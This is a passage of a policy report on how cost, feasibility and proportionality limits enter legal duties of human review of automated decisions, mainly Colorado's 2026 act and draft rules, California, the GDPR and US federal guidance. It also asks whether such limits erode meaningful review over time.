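# Cost limits on human review of automated decisions, and whether they weaken oversight over time

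## What is a duty of human review, and how does cost enter it?

A duty of human review is a rule that a person must check an automated decision, either before it takes effect or when someone affected by it asks. Lawmakers have attached such duties to decisions about loans, jobs, insurance and public benefits, among other things, because they expect a person who reads the file to notice the software's mistakes. The duties are seldom absolute, and many require the deployer (the organisation that uses the software to make or guide decisions about people) to provide review only to the extent that it is reasonable, feasible or proportionate. A cost limit is wording that lets a deployer give less review, or none, because of expense, effort, volume or feasibility.

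One worry is that cost limits shrink human review year by year, as the number of automated decisions grows and reviewers' time stays expensive. Testing this hypothesis takes some care, because deployers also cut review to save money under rules that contain no cost limit. Cuts caused by this unwritten cost pressure are poor evidence about the effects of written limits, and vice versa.

### One refused loan

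Suppose that in February 2027 a woman in Denver applies online for a car loan. The lender's software calculates a score from her income, debts and payment history, and sends a refusal within seconds because the score is below the lender's cut-off. No employee has looked at the file. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers lending decisions from 1 January 2027, gives the lender thirty days to describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and to explain her rights. She asks for the data and finds that it includes a debt she paid off two years ago, so she asks for a correction and for a human to review the decision.

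A human review can be thorough or cursory. A loan officer might open the application, read the letter confirming that the debt is closed, and approve the loan, or refuse it because the applicant's income is too low anyway. Or an employee with forty such requests to clear before lunch might glance at the score, click "confirm" and send a letter stating that a member of staff has reviewed the decision. If both reviews end in a refusal, the applicant will struggle to tell them apart.

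Her case is invented, but its first half is ordinary. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) describes a German dispute that reached the EU's Court of Justice. A man lost a loan because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA, then sought access to his data and correction of what he believed were errors.

### When the human looks, and how hard

The Denver applicant got review on request. Her lender could instead have had a person check every application before sending a decision, but that would have cost far more. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and its software refuses 30,000 of them (again, the figures are made up). If a proper check takes twenty minutes, checking every application in advance takes about 33,000 hours of staff time. If one in twenty refused applicants asks for a review, review on request takes 500 hours. Review on request misses wrongly refused applicants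 who do not know about the mistake or never ask for a review. It also misses nearly all mistaken approvals, since hardly anyone complains about those.

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, training and time to change the decision. It is nominal when a person signs off on the decision but could not, or in practice does not, change it. The Colorado General Assembly's definition requires a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, is trained for the task, considers the available relevant primary evidence, knows the system's purpose, limits and main factors, and does not "default to the system output". The definition does not mention time, which accounts for most of the cost of review. One could argue that it implicitly requires enough time, because nobody can consider the evidence properly in two minutes, but a deployer under pressure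 will probably argue otherwise.

Giving reviewers formal authority to overrule a system is not enough either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warned in September 2025 that reviewers may lack the independence, expertise or confidence to use that authority, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

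Outsiders cannot watch a reviewer think, so they count outcomes. The figure they most often have is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. The figure they would like is the detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer who sees them recognises as wrong. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision and always correct the errors they spot, then

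reversal rate = share of reviewed decisions that are wrong × detection rate.

A low reversal rate does not, on its own, show whether the software is accurate or the reviewers are careful. Reviewers would reverse 2 per cent of decisions if good software got 2 per cent wrong and careful reviewers caught every error, but also if bad software got 20 per cent wrong and tired reviewers caught one error in ten.

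### Five ways for cost to enter a rule

The clearest cost limit is one written into the law. The Colorado General Assembly gave people an opportunity for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act doesn't define the phrase, and the legislators told the state's attorney general to clarify the section by rule. The word "commercially" suggests that a deployer may weigh the cost of a review, but the act doesn't specify whether to weigh it against the size of the loan, the firm's margin or the harm to the applicant.

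**Feasibility.** The law that the 2026 act replaced had a different limit. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". Read literally, this has little to do with money. A loan officer can nearly always reread an application; it is merely expensive to have one do so. The limit would bite where nobody can reconstruct what went into the decision. The two ideas can blur, though, because a deployer that saves money by building a system with no way for staff to reopen a case has made review infeasible through its own economies. (The same clause excused the deployer from offering an appeal where delay might endanger the consumer's life or safety. That is an exception, but not a cost limit.)

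Under a **proportionality** rule, the amount of oversight increases with the stakes. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) currently governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. It states that risk practices "should be proportionate to the anticipated risk" and aims to reduce "redundancy and unnecessary burden". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires human oversight of a high-risk system to match its risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. A proportionality rule need not mention money, but cost still matters because a small risk does not justify expensive oversight.

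Some rules have no ordinary cost limit but do have a **scope threshold**, meaning they apply only to decisions that no human takes part in. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but a deployer that relies on the ones for contracts or consent must offer human intervention. A deployer that has an employee click through the results at the end of the process can argue that the decisions are no longer "solely" automated, which would let it avoid the article for the cost of one low-paid employee. The usual reading of "solely" is meant to prevent this. As Privacy Laws & Business explains, it covers decisions without *meaningful* human involvement. In the SCHUFA case, the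 Court of Justice went further and treated the score itself as the automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it.

US federal guidance has a similar threshold. OMB requires its minimum safeguards only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Kupor (2026), the head of the government's personnel agency, interpreted that test for hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. He advised that an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. But he said explicitly that if officials approve outputs without examining the record, the use is high-impact despite "the nominal review step".

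Agencies may not always keep to that distinction. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says that agencies have often classed a tool as not high-impact because it does not directly make the decision, even when it strongly influences the outcome. Real review also releases the agency from OMB's requirements for testing, impact assessment and monitoring, so if the review later becomes less thorough and nobody reclassifies the tool, those safeguards are missing too.

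**Waiver.** Finally, a rule can let an official waive the duty. OMB's minimum safeguards include timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of the safeguards for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would either leave people's safety or rights at greater risk on balance or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Cost could enter through the second ground, since an officer might well describe a backlog or a shortage of reviewers as an impediment. The officer cannot delegate the waiver power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within thirty days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

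Departments can write looser waivers into their own rules. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the power comes with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions presumably still apply to waivers of the safeguards OMB imposes.

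### Who decides that review costs too much, and who must prove it

| How cost enters | Who decides first | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness (Colorado, 2026) | The deployer | No clause assigns the burden; only the attorney general can enforce the duty |
| Feasibility (Colorado, 2024) | The deployer | No clause assigned the burden for this limit |
| Proportionality (AI Act) | The system's maker, then the deployer | The maker, if an authority asks it to show conformity |
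| Scope threshold (GDPR) | The deployer, through the way it staffs the process | The deployer, under its general duty to be able to show compliance |
| Waiver (US agencies) | The agency's chief AI officer | The same officer, in a written finding |

In every row, the first judgement is made by someone who pays for the review or has a reason to want the system running. This includes the chief AI officers, whose job under OMB's memo includes promoting the adoption of AI. These people may still judge well, and they know the most about what a review costs. But their interest in the outcome makes the burden of proof important, because the deployer holds the cost figures, and a regulator that had to prove a review affordable would first have to obtain them.

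Colorado's two laws do not settle who must prove whether human review was feasible. The 2024 act put the burden of proof on deployers who claimed an exemption or who argued in their defense that they had discovered and cured a violation. The words "if technically feasible" are part of the duty itself, not an exemption or a defense, so a deployer could argue that it had no duty and therefore nothing to prove. A deployer could make the same argument under the 2026 wording. A refused applicant cannot challenge that argument under the 2026 act, because only the attorney general can enforce the act and it creates no new right to sue.

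### Whether review happens, and how thorough it is

A cost limit can restrict whether a decision is reviewed or how much work goes into the review, and either restriction can save the same amount. The lender that spends 33,000 hours checking 100,000 applications could cut that time by nine tenths by checking only 10,000 of them for twenty minutes each, or by checking all 100,000 for two minutes each.

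The first cut is easy to see, because ninety thousand people have no reviewer. Refused applicants who ask for one are turned down, and a regulator can count those denials. The second cut is harder to detect. The lender can still truthfully report that a human reviews every application, and the applicant gets a letter from a person. To find the change, someone would have to measure the minutes spent on each file or slip known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers caught them.

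The wording of a rule probably influences whether deployers cut the number of reviews or their depth. "If technically feasible" determines whether there is any human review, while proportionality mainly affects how thorough it is. Article 22 gives deployers a reason to include a human, so the pressure is to save money on what that human does, and the rule then works only if someone checks that the involvement is meaningful. Colorado's "to the extent commercially reasonable" could mean that a deployer may decline some reviews but must carry out the rest to the full statutory standard, or that a partial review is enough when a full one is too expensive. The first reading fits better with the drafters' careful definition of "meaningful human review", but "to the extent" suggests the second.

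### Erosion, and four questions for every case

Erosion is a fall over time in the share of decisions that get meaningful review, without a matching fall in errors or harm. This share is the proportion of decisions that a human reviews multiplied by the proportion of those reviews that are meaningful. If a deployer reviews every decision and six in ten reviews are meaningful, the share is 60 per cent. If only one in ten reviews is later meaningful, the share falls to 10 per cent, even though the deployer still reviews every decision.

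The second half of the definition is needed because less review is sometimes the right answer. If better software cuts wrong refusals from eight in a hundred to one in a hundred, a lender that halves its reviewing staff may only be saving money. The definition includes "over time" because erosion requires the level of review to fall from where it began. A rule with a generous cost limit that produces very little review from its first day may be a bad rule, but it hasn't eroded review. Growth also complicates the count, since the number of reviews can rise every year while the share of decisions reviewed falls.

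Four questions therefore apply to any case that someone offers as an example:

1. What was the wording of the rule, and did it contain a cost limit?
2. Did the deployer, or whoever changed the practice, give cost as the ground?
3. What did anyone measure before the change and after it?
4. What else could explain the change?

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and advisers had formal authority to override it. According to Simmons & Simmons, heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so. Their account mentions no cost limit in the rule. The heavy workloads may suggest a shortage of money, but nobody in the account gives cost as a reason. The account also lacks override figures for two different dates, and the poor training and unclear guidelines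 might explain the advisers' passivity even if the budget played no part. The case is a fair example of nominal review, but it cannot count as erosion because the advisers may have been just as stretched in 2014 as they were in 2019.

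## How are Colorado and California writing cost into the right to human review?

New rules on automated decisions take effect in both Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. They show how officials draft cost limits on human review, and what businesses and consumer groups try to change. They can't yet show whether a cost limit reduces review, because nobody has had a decision reviewed under either state's rules.

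### From "technically feasible" to "commercially reasonable"

Colorado has gone through three wordings of the right to human review in about two years. The 2024 act, which never took effect, required human review on appeal "if technically feasible". An early proposal to replace it was looser. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law*, companies would have told people how to request meaningful human review or reconsideration "if available", so a company with no reviewers could presumably have offered no review. The bill that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026 falls between the two. It requires companies to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company can cite expense as a reason not to offer review but can't simply decline.

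The right is also narrower than the act's list of covered fields suggests. The act treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms. It exempts most health organisations covered by federal medical privacy law, except when they make employment decisions, and lets many schools use their existing appeal procedures. Lenders, landlords, employers and benefit agencies are still covered, and lenders' trade associations have been among the most active critics of the rules.

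A company that breaks the act commits a deceptive trade practice, but only the attorney general can take action against it. If he thinks the company can fix the violation, he must first send a notice and give it sixty days to do so. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the notice requirement expires in 2030. A lender that wrongly refuses reviews because of their cost may therefore only be told to carry them out the first time. For the first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to enforce the act, assuming the work would take two fifths of one full-time employee.

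From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on the lawsuits he has filed and the cure periods he has offered. The act does not require anyone to publish how many people asked for a review, how many got one, or how many decisions changed, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether review is weakening.

### What a reviewer would have to do

Colorado's legislators left the details to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose office took informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A companion document, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, describes human review as something consumers receive "in certain situations". According to the document, Rule 7 is meant to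 clarify when review is meaningful and when it is commercially reasonable.

Rule 7.7 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* added several requirements to the act's definition of meaningful human review. The reviewer must, "whenever feasible", be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Senior managers must not steer the result, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Where possible, the company must suspend the adverse decision during the review. It has ten days to acknowledge a request and forty-five to finish the review, and its reply must give reasons specific to the evidence rather than restate how the software works.

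The company must also keep a record of each review, including the reviewer's training, the evidence available, a written justification and "review timestamps". The timestamps could be the most useful of these, because if they mark the start and end of each review, an investigator could check whether the time reviewers spend on a file has fallen, for example from twenty minutes to two.

The draft prohibits automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. This prevents a company from satisfying the duty by having a second piece of software do the review and a person sign it. It also sets a minimum cost, since the company can't replace the reviewer's work with cheaper computing. However, reviewers also lose tools that might have pointed them to errors. The same rule allows a review to include repairing the original system and running the decision again. The act's definition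 of the technology also excludes some tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, so a reviewer might still work from a machine-written summary of the file.

### Seven factors and a burden of proof

The draft lists seven factors for judging how much review is commercially reasonable. A company must weigh them together, and none is decisive on its own. The right-hand column below is an assessment of each factor, not part of the draft.

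| Factor in draft Rule 7.7 | Can the company's own staffing change it? |
|---|---|
| Type of review required | No; it depends on what may have gone wrong |
| Magnitude of the harm | No |
| Reversibility of the outcome | No |
| Value of reviewing the available primary evidence | Hardly, though poor record-keeping leaves less evidence to review |
| Company's size and capacity | Size, not much; capacity, yes |
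| Marginal cost and technical feasibility | Yes, in large part |
| Availability of qualified reviewers | Yes, if this means reviewers already on the payroll |

If the lender that refused the Denver car loan still employs loan officers, one more review costs it twenty minutes of pay, perhaps $15. A competitor that has fully automated its lending would first have to recruit and train a reviewer, and could put the cost of that first review at many thousands of dollars. The draft doesn't specify whether training counts towards marginal cost, or whether "availability" refers to the company's staff or the labour market. On the reading most favourable to companies, two applicants for the same loan, with the same error in their files, could have different rights because one lender had already dismissed its reviewers.

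The draft also uses "commercially reasonable" for the checks a company makes on a customer's identity, where a company that follows prevailing industry standards probably complies. The department gave no such assurance for human review. Doing so could have made the problem worse by letting every lender cut its reviews as soon as its competitors did.

Two other provisions counter the factors that companies control. The first presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", unless the company produces evidence that review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. Financial impossibility is much harder to prove than unreasonable expense. The last ground is somewhat circular, because a company will often have to review the file to find out whether review could change the outcome,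 so it may be harder to prove than it looks.

The second provision applies to every request, whatever the harm. The company bears the burden of showing, with "specific evidence", that review is not commercially reasonable. The act had left this open. Under the draft, a lender would need figures for its own costs and staff. Since the refused applicant still can't sue, only the attorney general is likely to demand those figures.

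### Two leases and a store card

The department worked through three examples, which are more revealing than the list of factors.

In the first, a property management company uses software to decide which low-income tenants may renew their leases. The software considers two years of rent payments and violations of the rental agreement. It predicts that one tenant is unlikely to pay, and the company declines to renew. The tenant obtains the data and finds that it lists violations but omits that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. The tenant requests a review and sends proof.

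The reviewer first decides what kind of review could help. Checking the software wouldn't, because the software would still lack the missing information, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. The next question is whether reading it is commercially reasonable. Housing is a basic human need, so the presumption applies, and the company must go ahead unless it can prove that the review is impossible or pointless. The department doesn't consider whether losing this lease is irreversible, although the tenant might find another flat. If ordinary non-renewals qualify, the presumption is wider than its wording suggests.

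The second example is the same except that the data is correct, showing a tenant with no violations who has always paid in full and on time. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and concludes that a meaningful review requires examining the software. The company would face a "particularly high burden" to show that such an audit is unreasonable. If the audit finds a fault, the company can repair the system and rerun the decision or, if repair isn't possible, have a person judge the evidence afresh.

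This seems a roundabout way to help someone with a perfect payment record. An employee could read the rent ledger in a few minutes, whereas auditing a vendor's software might cost a small landlord more than a year's rent on the flat. Because the draft starts with the expensive kind of review, the landlord has a better argument that review costs too much.

In the third example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, software refuses the application, and the shopper asks for human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal. The reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence "because the ADMT functioned as expected" (ADMT is the act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology).

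The example fits poorly with the act's own definition, under which the reviewer considers available primary evidence and does not default to the system output. There is a reasonable case for a lighter review here, since a card at one shop matters less than a home, the shopper has not disputed any particular fact, and if the threshold is fixed, a long look at the file would probably end in the same refusal. But a credit score can be wrong because somebody else's debt is in the file, and checking that the software functioned as expected would not reveal the error. A shopper who knew about the debt could send proof and get the kind of review the first tenant got, but one who didn't know would get only a check of the software.

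The seven factors don't affect the store-card result. The saving comes from how the department describes what counts as a review, so the company never has to argue, or prove with specific evidence, that anything was too expensive. For errors in the underlying data, that check is close to nominal review.

### What each side wanted changed

Lenders complained most concretely about time. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), a trade body for consumer lenders, said a review function needs qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence, and systems for tracking and documentation. It argued that a company can't responsibly create all this "in a matter of weeks" and asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement after the final rules. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for securities firms and banks, proposed that enforcement begin in January 2028. The argument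 for more time is a good one, since lenders who hire in a rush will probably hire worse reviewers, but it concerns a startup cost and doesn't justify reviewing less once the staff are in place.

SIFMA also objected to the rule on independence. It wanted to define a proper review by "competence and authority" rather than organisational separation. In a specialised team, the people who understand a decision best may all report to the same manager, and an outsider may cost more and notice less. But a subordinate has obvious reasons not to overrule the boss, and the draft already made an exception for cases where separation isn't feasible. SIFMA also argued that the attorney general had no power to make companies suspend a decision during review. It supported the draft's deadlines for responding to requests, which suggests that its members would accept forty-five days.

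The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, made what may be the best argument for some limit on review. CCIA (2026) warned that if the duties extend to minor price differences and routine operations, companies will spread their resources thinly and human review will become "a procedural formality". For example, a lender that budgets 500 hours for 1,500 requests can spend twenty minutes on each, but if trivial requests bring the total to 4,500, each gets less than seven minutes. CCIA proposed a threshold based on how much the decision matters to the person. A company couldn't move that threshold by cutting staff, as it could a limit based on what it can afford.

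The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) focused on human involvement before the decision. It argued in July that a company should fall outside the act if an employee exercises independent judgment, even if that employee frequently agrees with the software. For the Chamber, the test is whether employees have the practical ability to override the software, "not whether they routinely do so". The Chamber is right that frequent agreement proves little on its own. But the proof it suggested was documented procedures, override capabilities and training programmes, and a company could have all of these while its staff approved everything unread. In its September comments, the Chamber asked the department for objective indicators of meaningful involvement, but its examples were again mostly powers that a reviewer holds, such as authority to reject a recommendation.

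Consumer groups had the opposite worry. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the attorney general's use of his rule-making power. By October, they considered the proposed rules a positive step but thought they had too many loopholes. EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility. The store-card example lends some support to this concern, as do the factors that a company can influence through its own hiring. Loopholes are also a more serious problem when a single office has to find them all.

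### The autumn revisions, and a lawsuit

The department issued an interim draft on 6 October that moved human review from Rule 7.7 to Rule 8.7. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He acknowledged "constructive revisions" elsewhere but objected that Rule 8.7 was still more prescriptive than the act, which he said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This omits a good part of the act's definition, including the duty to consider evidence. His objection would have been stronger against the draft's rules on independence and automated help, because neither appears in that definition.

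Crenshaw also complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Under Colorado's procedure, anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the draft's publication in the state register. The standard depends partly on marginal cost, but both sides were arguing over it without a public figure for the cost of a review. The department kept the January start date but told companies that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted something binding, such as a twelve-month delay or a staged timetable. Its staged version would have put meaningful human review among the first duties to take effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups pressed the attorney general again on the timetable at the hearing on 26 October.

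The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, cautioned on 3 December that they were not yet final. The adopted rules keep the deadlines of ten and forty-five days and the ban on automated help in the review. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the definition of financial services now expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, so lenders may have to review decisions about existing loans as well as new applications.

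The largest addition to the August draft concerns which decisions the act covers. Under the adopted text that Staney quotes, a score or ranking about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the company looked at it before or while deciding. A company can rebut this presumption by showing that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information, and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. The act's definition of meaningful review leaves out time, but the rules now include it in the test for whether the act applies.

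A company can therefore handle refusals in two ways. It can have a person study each case properly before refusing, which may take the decision outside the act, or it can let the software refuse and offer review afterwards. For the imaginary lender with 30,000 refusals a year, studying each case for twenty minutes would take 10,000 hours, while reviewing only the one in twenty who ask would take 500. Few lenders will spend twenty times as many hours to avoid a duty to review. Some may be tempted to glance at each case before refusing, but the evidence about time should stop a glance from counting.

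None of this is enforceable for now. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. The court order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney. If the suspension continues into 2027, no one will be enforcing the rules when the first reviews are due. A low number of reviews in those months would be weak evidence about the cost limit, since companies may be waiting for the judge's ruling.

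### California's way

As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes them in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's main association, the regulations implementing California's consumer privacy act contain no equivalent of "commercially reasonable." Cost instead helps determine who and what the regulations cover.

California's rules apply only to businesses above a certain size. A company is exempt if its annual revenue is below about $28 million, it handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and it makes no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. Colorado has no such exemption and also covers nonprofits, but it treats size as one factor in deciding how much review to require. A small lender can tell from its accounts that it owes nobody a review in California, but in Colorado it would have to defend each refusal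 to review with specific evidence.

California's regulations also cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that no person is properly involved when a business relies on the output for a significant decision. To count as involved, an employee must understand what the output means and how to apply it, weigh it together with whatever else is relevant, and have the power to decide differently. Colorado's test is broader at the outset, including any tool that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision, but then depends on whether the tool materially influenced the result. A lender whose loan officer studies every score and the rest of the file would fall outside California's regulations, but in Colorado it would start with a presumption to rebut.

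Once the regulations apply, the business must either let people opt out of the automated decision and use an alternative process, or offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. For admission and hiring decisions, neither is required if the business uses the technology solely to assess a person's ability to perform, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

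A business can therefore pick whichever safeguard costs less. Suppose the lender with 100,000 applicants operated in California, and an employee spent twenty minutes on the application of each person who opted out. If 5 per cent of applicants opted out, the lender would need nearly 1,700 hours of staff time, compared with 500 hours for appeals from one in twenty of those it refused. Offering the opt-out would cost less only if fewer than 1.5 per cent of applicants used it. On these numbers, most lenders would offer the appeal, and would owe it to every eligible person who asked, however expensive the case. Their main chance to save money comes earlier, when they decide how little an employee can do and still count as involved.

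## Why might a cost limit weaken review over time?

American judges have a rule of thumb for when a precaution is worth its cost. It comes from a case about the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its bargee, or caretaker, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for skipping a precaution when B is less than P × L.

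A reviewer does much the same job as a bargee, since a company pays both to be present in case something goes wrong. But a reviewer can look straight at a wrong decision and miss the error, so the formula needs another term. Hand's treatment of the damages supports adding one. He thought a bargee could not have stopped the barge from breaking away, because the men who checked her lines would have ignored him. He therefore reduced the owner's compensation only for the sinking, which a bargee could have prevented. Adapted in the same spirit, the test is that a deployer owes a review when

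cost of the review < error rate × detection rate × harm per error.

This adaptation is an illustration, not a legal test. Colorado's draft rules list cost and harm among their factors but give no formula for combining them.

Suppose that 4 per cent of a lender's refusals are wrong, reviewers recognise 60 per cent of the wrong ones, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant $500. A review is then worth 0.04 × 0.60 × $500 = $12, so the lender must provide one if it costs $10. If the reviewers lose skill and recognise only 40 per cent of the wrong refusals, a review is worth $8 and the lender no longer has to provide it, even though the software errs as often as before.

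The reversal rate has meanwhile fallen from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent. A manager who assumes that the reviewers are as good as ever will conclude that the software's error rate has dropped from 4 per cent to about 2.7. The value of a review is the reversal rate times the harm, so it is $8 whether the software has improved or the reviewers have got worse. If the software had improved, the lender could reasonably stop reviewing. But it hasn't, so the lender should consider retraining its reviewers, which would pay for itself at anything under $2 a case.

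The model leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, and the value of a review that uncovers a fault affecting thousands of other files. It also uses the average error rate, though people who ask for a review probably have better grounds than average. If 10 per cent of the refusals they challenge are wrong, a review is worth $20 even with the weaker reviewers. Review on request should therefore keep passing a cost test for longer than review of every file.

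A drop in detection could justify one cut to review. Review would keep shrinking only if each cut made the next easier to justify, which could happen in at least five ways.

### Errors that nobody counts

A lender eventually learns about many of its mistaken approvals because those borrowers default, but it has no comparable way to learn about mistaken refusals, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A defendant held in jail cannot fail to appear for trial, so the court never finds out whether detention was necessary. The same paper reports that testing credit models on approved applicants gives systematically wrong estimates of their accuracy for all applicants.

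The gap in outcome data can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, which include 53,367 loans with a known outcome and 337,277 rejected applications with none. Almost half of all the applications came from people with credit scores below 660. None of them received a loan, so an analyst could not estimate their outcomes by looking at similar people who did.

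Human review is one of the few ways to find errors among a lender's refusals. When the lender reviews fewer refusals, it records fewer errors, which looks like evidence that review wasn't needed. This process can start by chance. If reviewers normally reverse 2.4 per cent of decisions, a batch of 50 reviews has about a 30 per cent chance of containing no reversals. If a manager stops the reviews after such a batch, there will be no later figures to correct the impression that review is unnecessary. An unusually high number of reversals does get corrected, because the manager will continue the reviews and later batches will bring the estimate back down.

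Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved a general version of this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect. In his example, a learner tries something whose true average payoff is zero. After two tries, the learner takes ten more if the results were good but only one more if they were bad. About 59 per cent of such learners end up with an average below zero, even though they add up their results correctly. The bias arises even if the learner only cuts back on an option rather than abandoning it. It disappears if the number of tries is fixed, and fades as the tries accumulate.

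Denrell did not study human review, so applying the finding to lenders is an inference, though it seems fairly safe where the deployer sets the amount of review according to recent reversals. The mechanism also works without any cost limit in the rule. A written limit adds a legal use for the missing evidence, since a company could cite its short list of known errors to argue that review has little value.

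### Reviewers become scarce

Doing fewer reviews can make each one too expensive, because fixed costs are spread over fewer of them. Suppose the lender's $10 review consists of $9 for the reviewer's time and $1 for training and record-keeping, which cost $6,000 a year and are spread over 6,000 reviews. If the lender cuts the number of reviews to 1,000, the fixed cost rises to $6 per review and the total to $15. A review then fails the test even with the better reviewers, who make it worth $12.

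A regulator that counts only the cost of one more review would ignore the $6,000, at least until the last trained reviewer left and the lender had to spend it again. It could be argued that Colorado's draft allows costs to be counted this way.

Reviewers' skill can decline even if the organisation keeps its staff. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation where staff check work with the help of an automated checker. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, moving from the weakest checker to the strongest raised detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while the checker worked. When the strongest checker failed, people at first caught 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent in the organisation with the weakest checker.

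The organisation in that simulation bears the full cost of its errors and foresees that its people will lose skill, but it lets this happen because doing so is cheaper on average. Better-informed managers would therefore not prevent the loss, which makes the result more troubling for human review. However, the figures come from a model, and Gan and Gan point out that the existing evidence from medicine and aviation doesn't isolate the mechanism.

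Their simulated organisation also recovers. It starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap in detection has shrunk from 53 percentage points to 6. A lender that no longer has to provide reviews would have less reason to retrain anyone. Even a willing lender would have to wait for retraining to help. Gan and Gan calculate that if skill declines by a tenth each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation must start with about 37 per cent more skill than the job requires.

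New reviewers may also be harder to find. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people become expert partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer people who can later check the machines. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In lending, for example, people might need to process a few thousand ordinary applications before they can spot a bad refusal. The argument is plausible but still a prediction, and simulated cases might train reviewers just as well.

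Research on services in general suggests the same. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* fits a model to interviews, observations and archival data, and argues that services are prone to a vicious cycle of falling standards because they are intangible, labour-intensive and produced as the customer receives them. Human review clearly has the first two features.

### Human time looks expensive next to software

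Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

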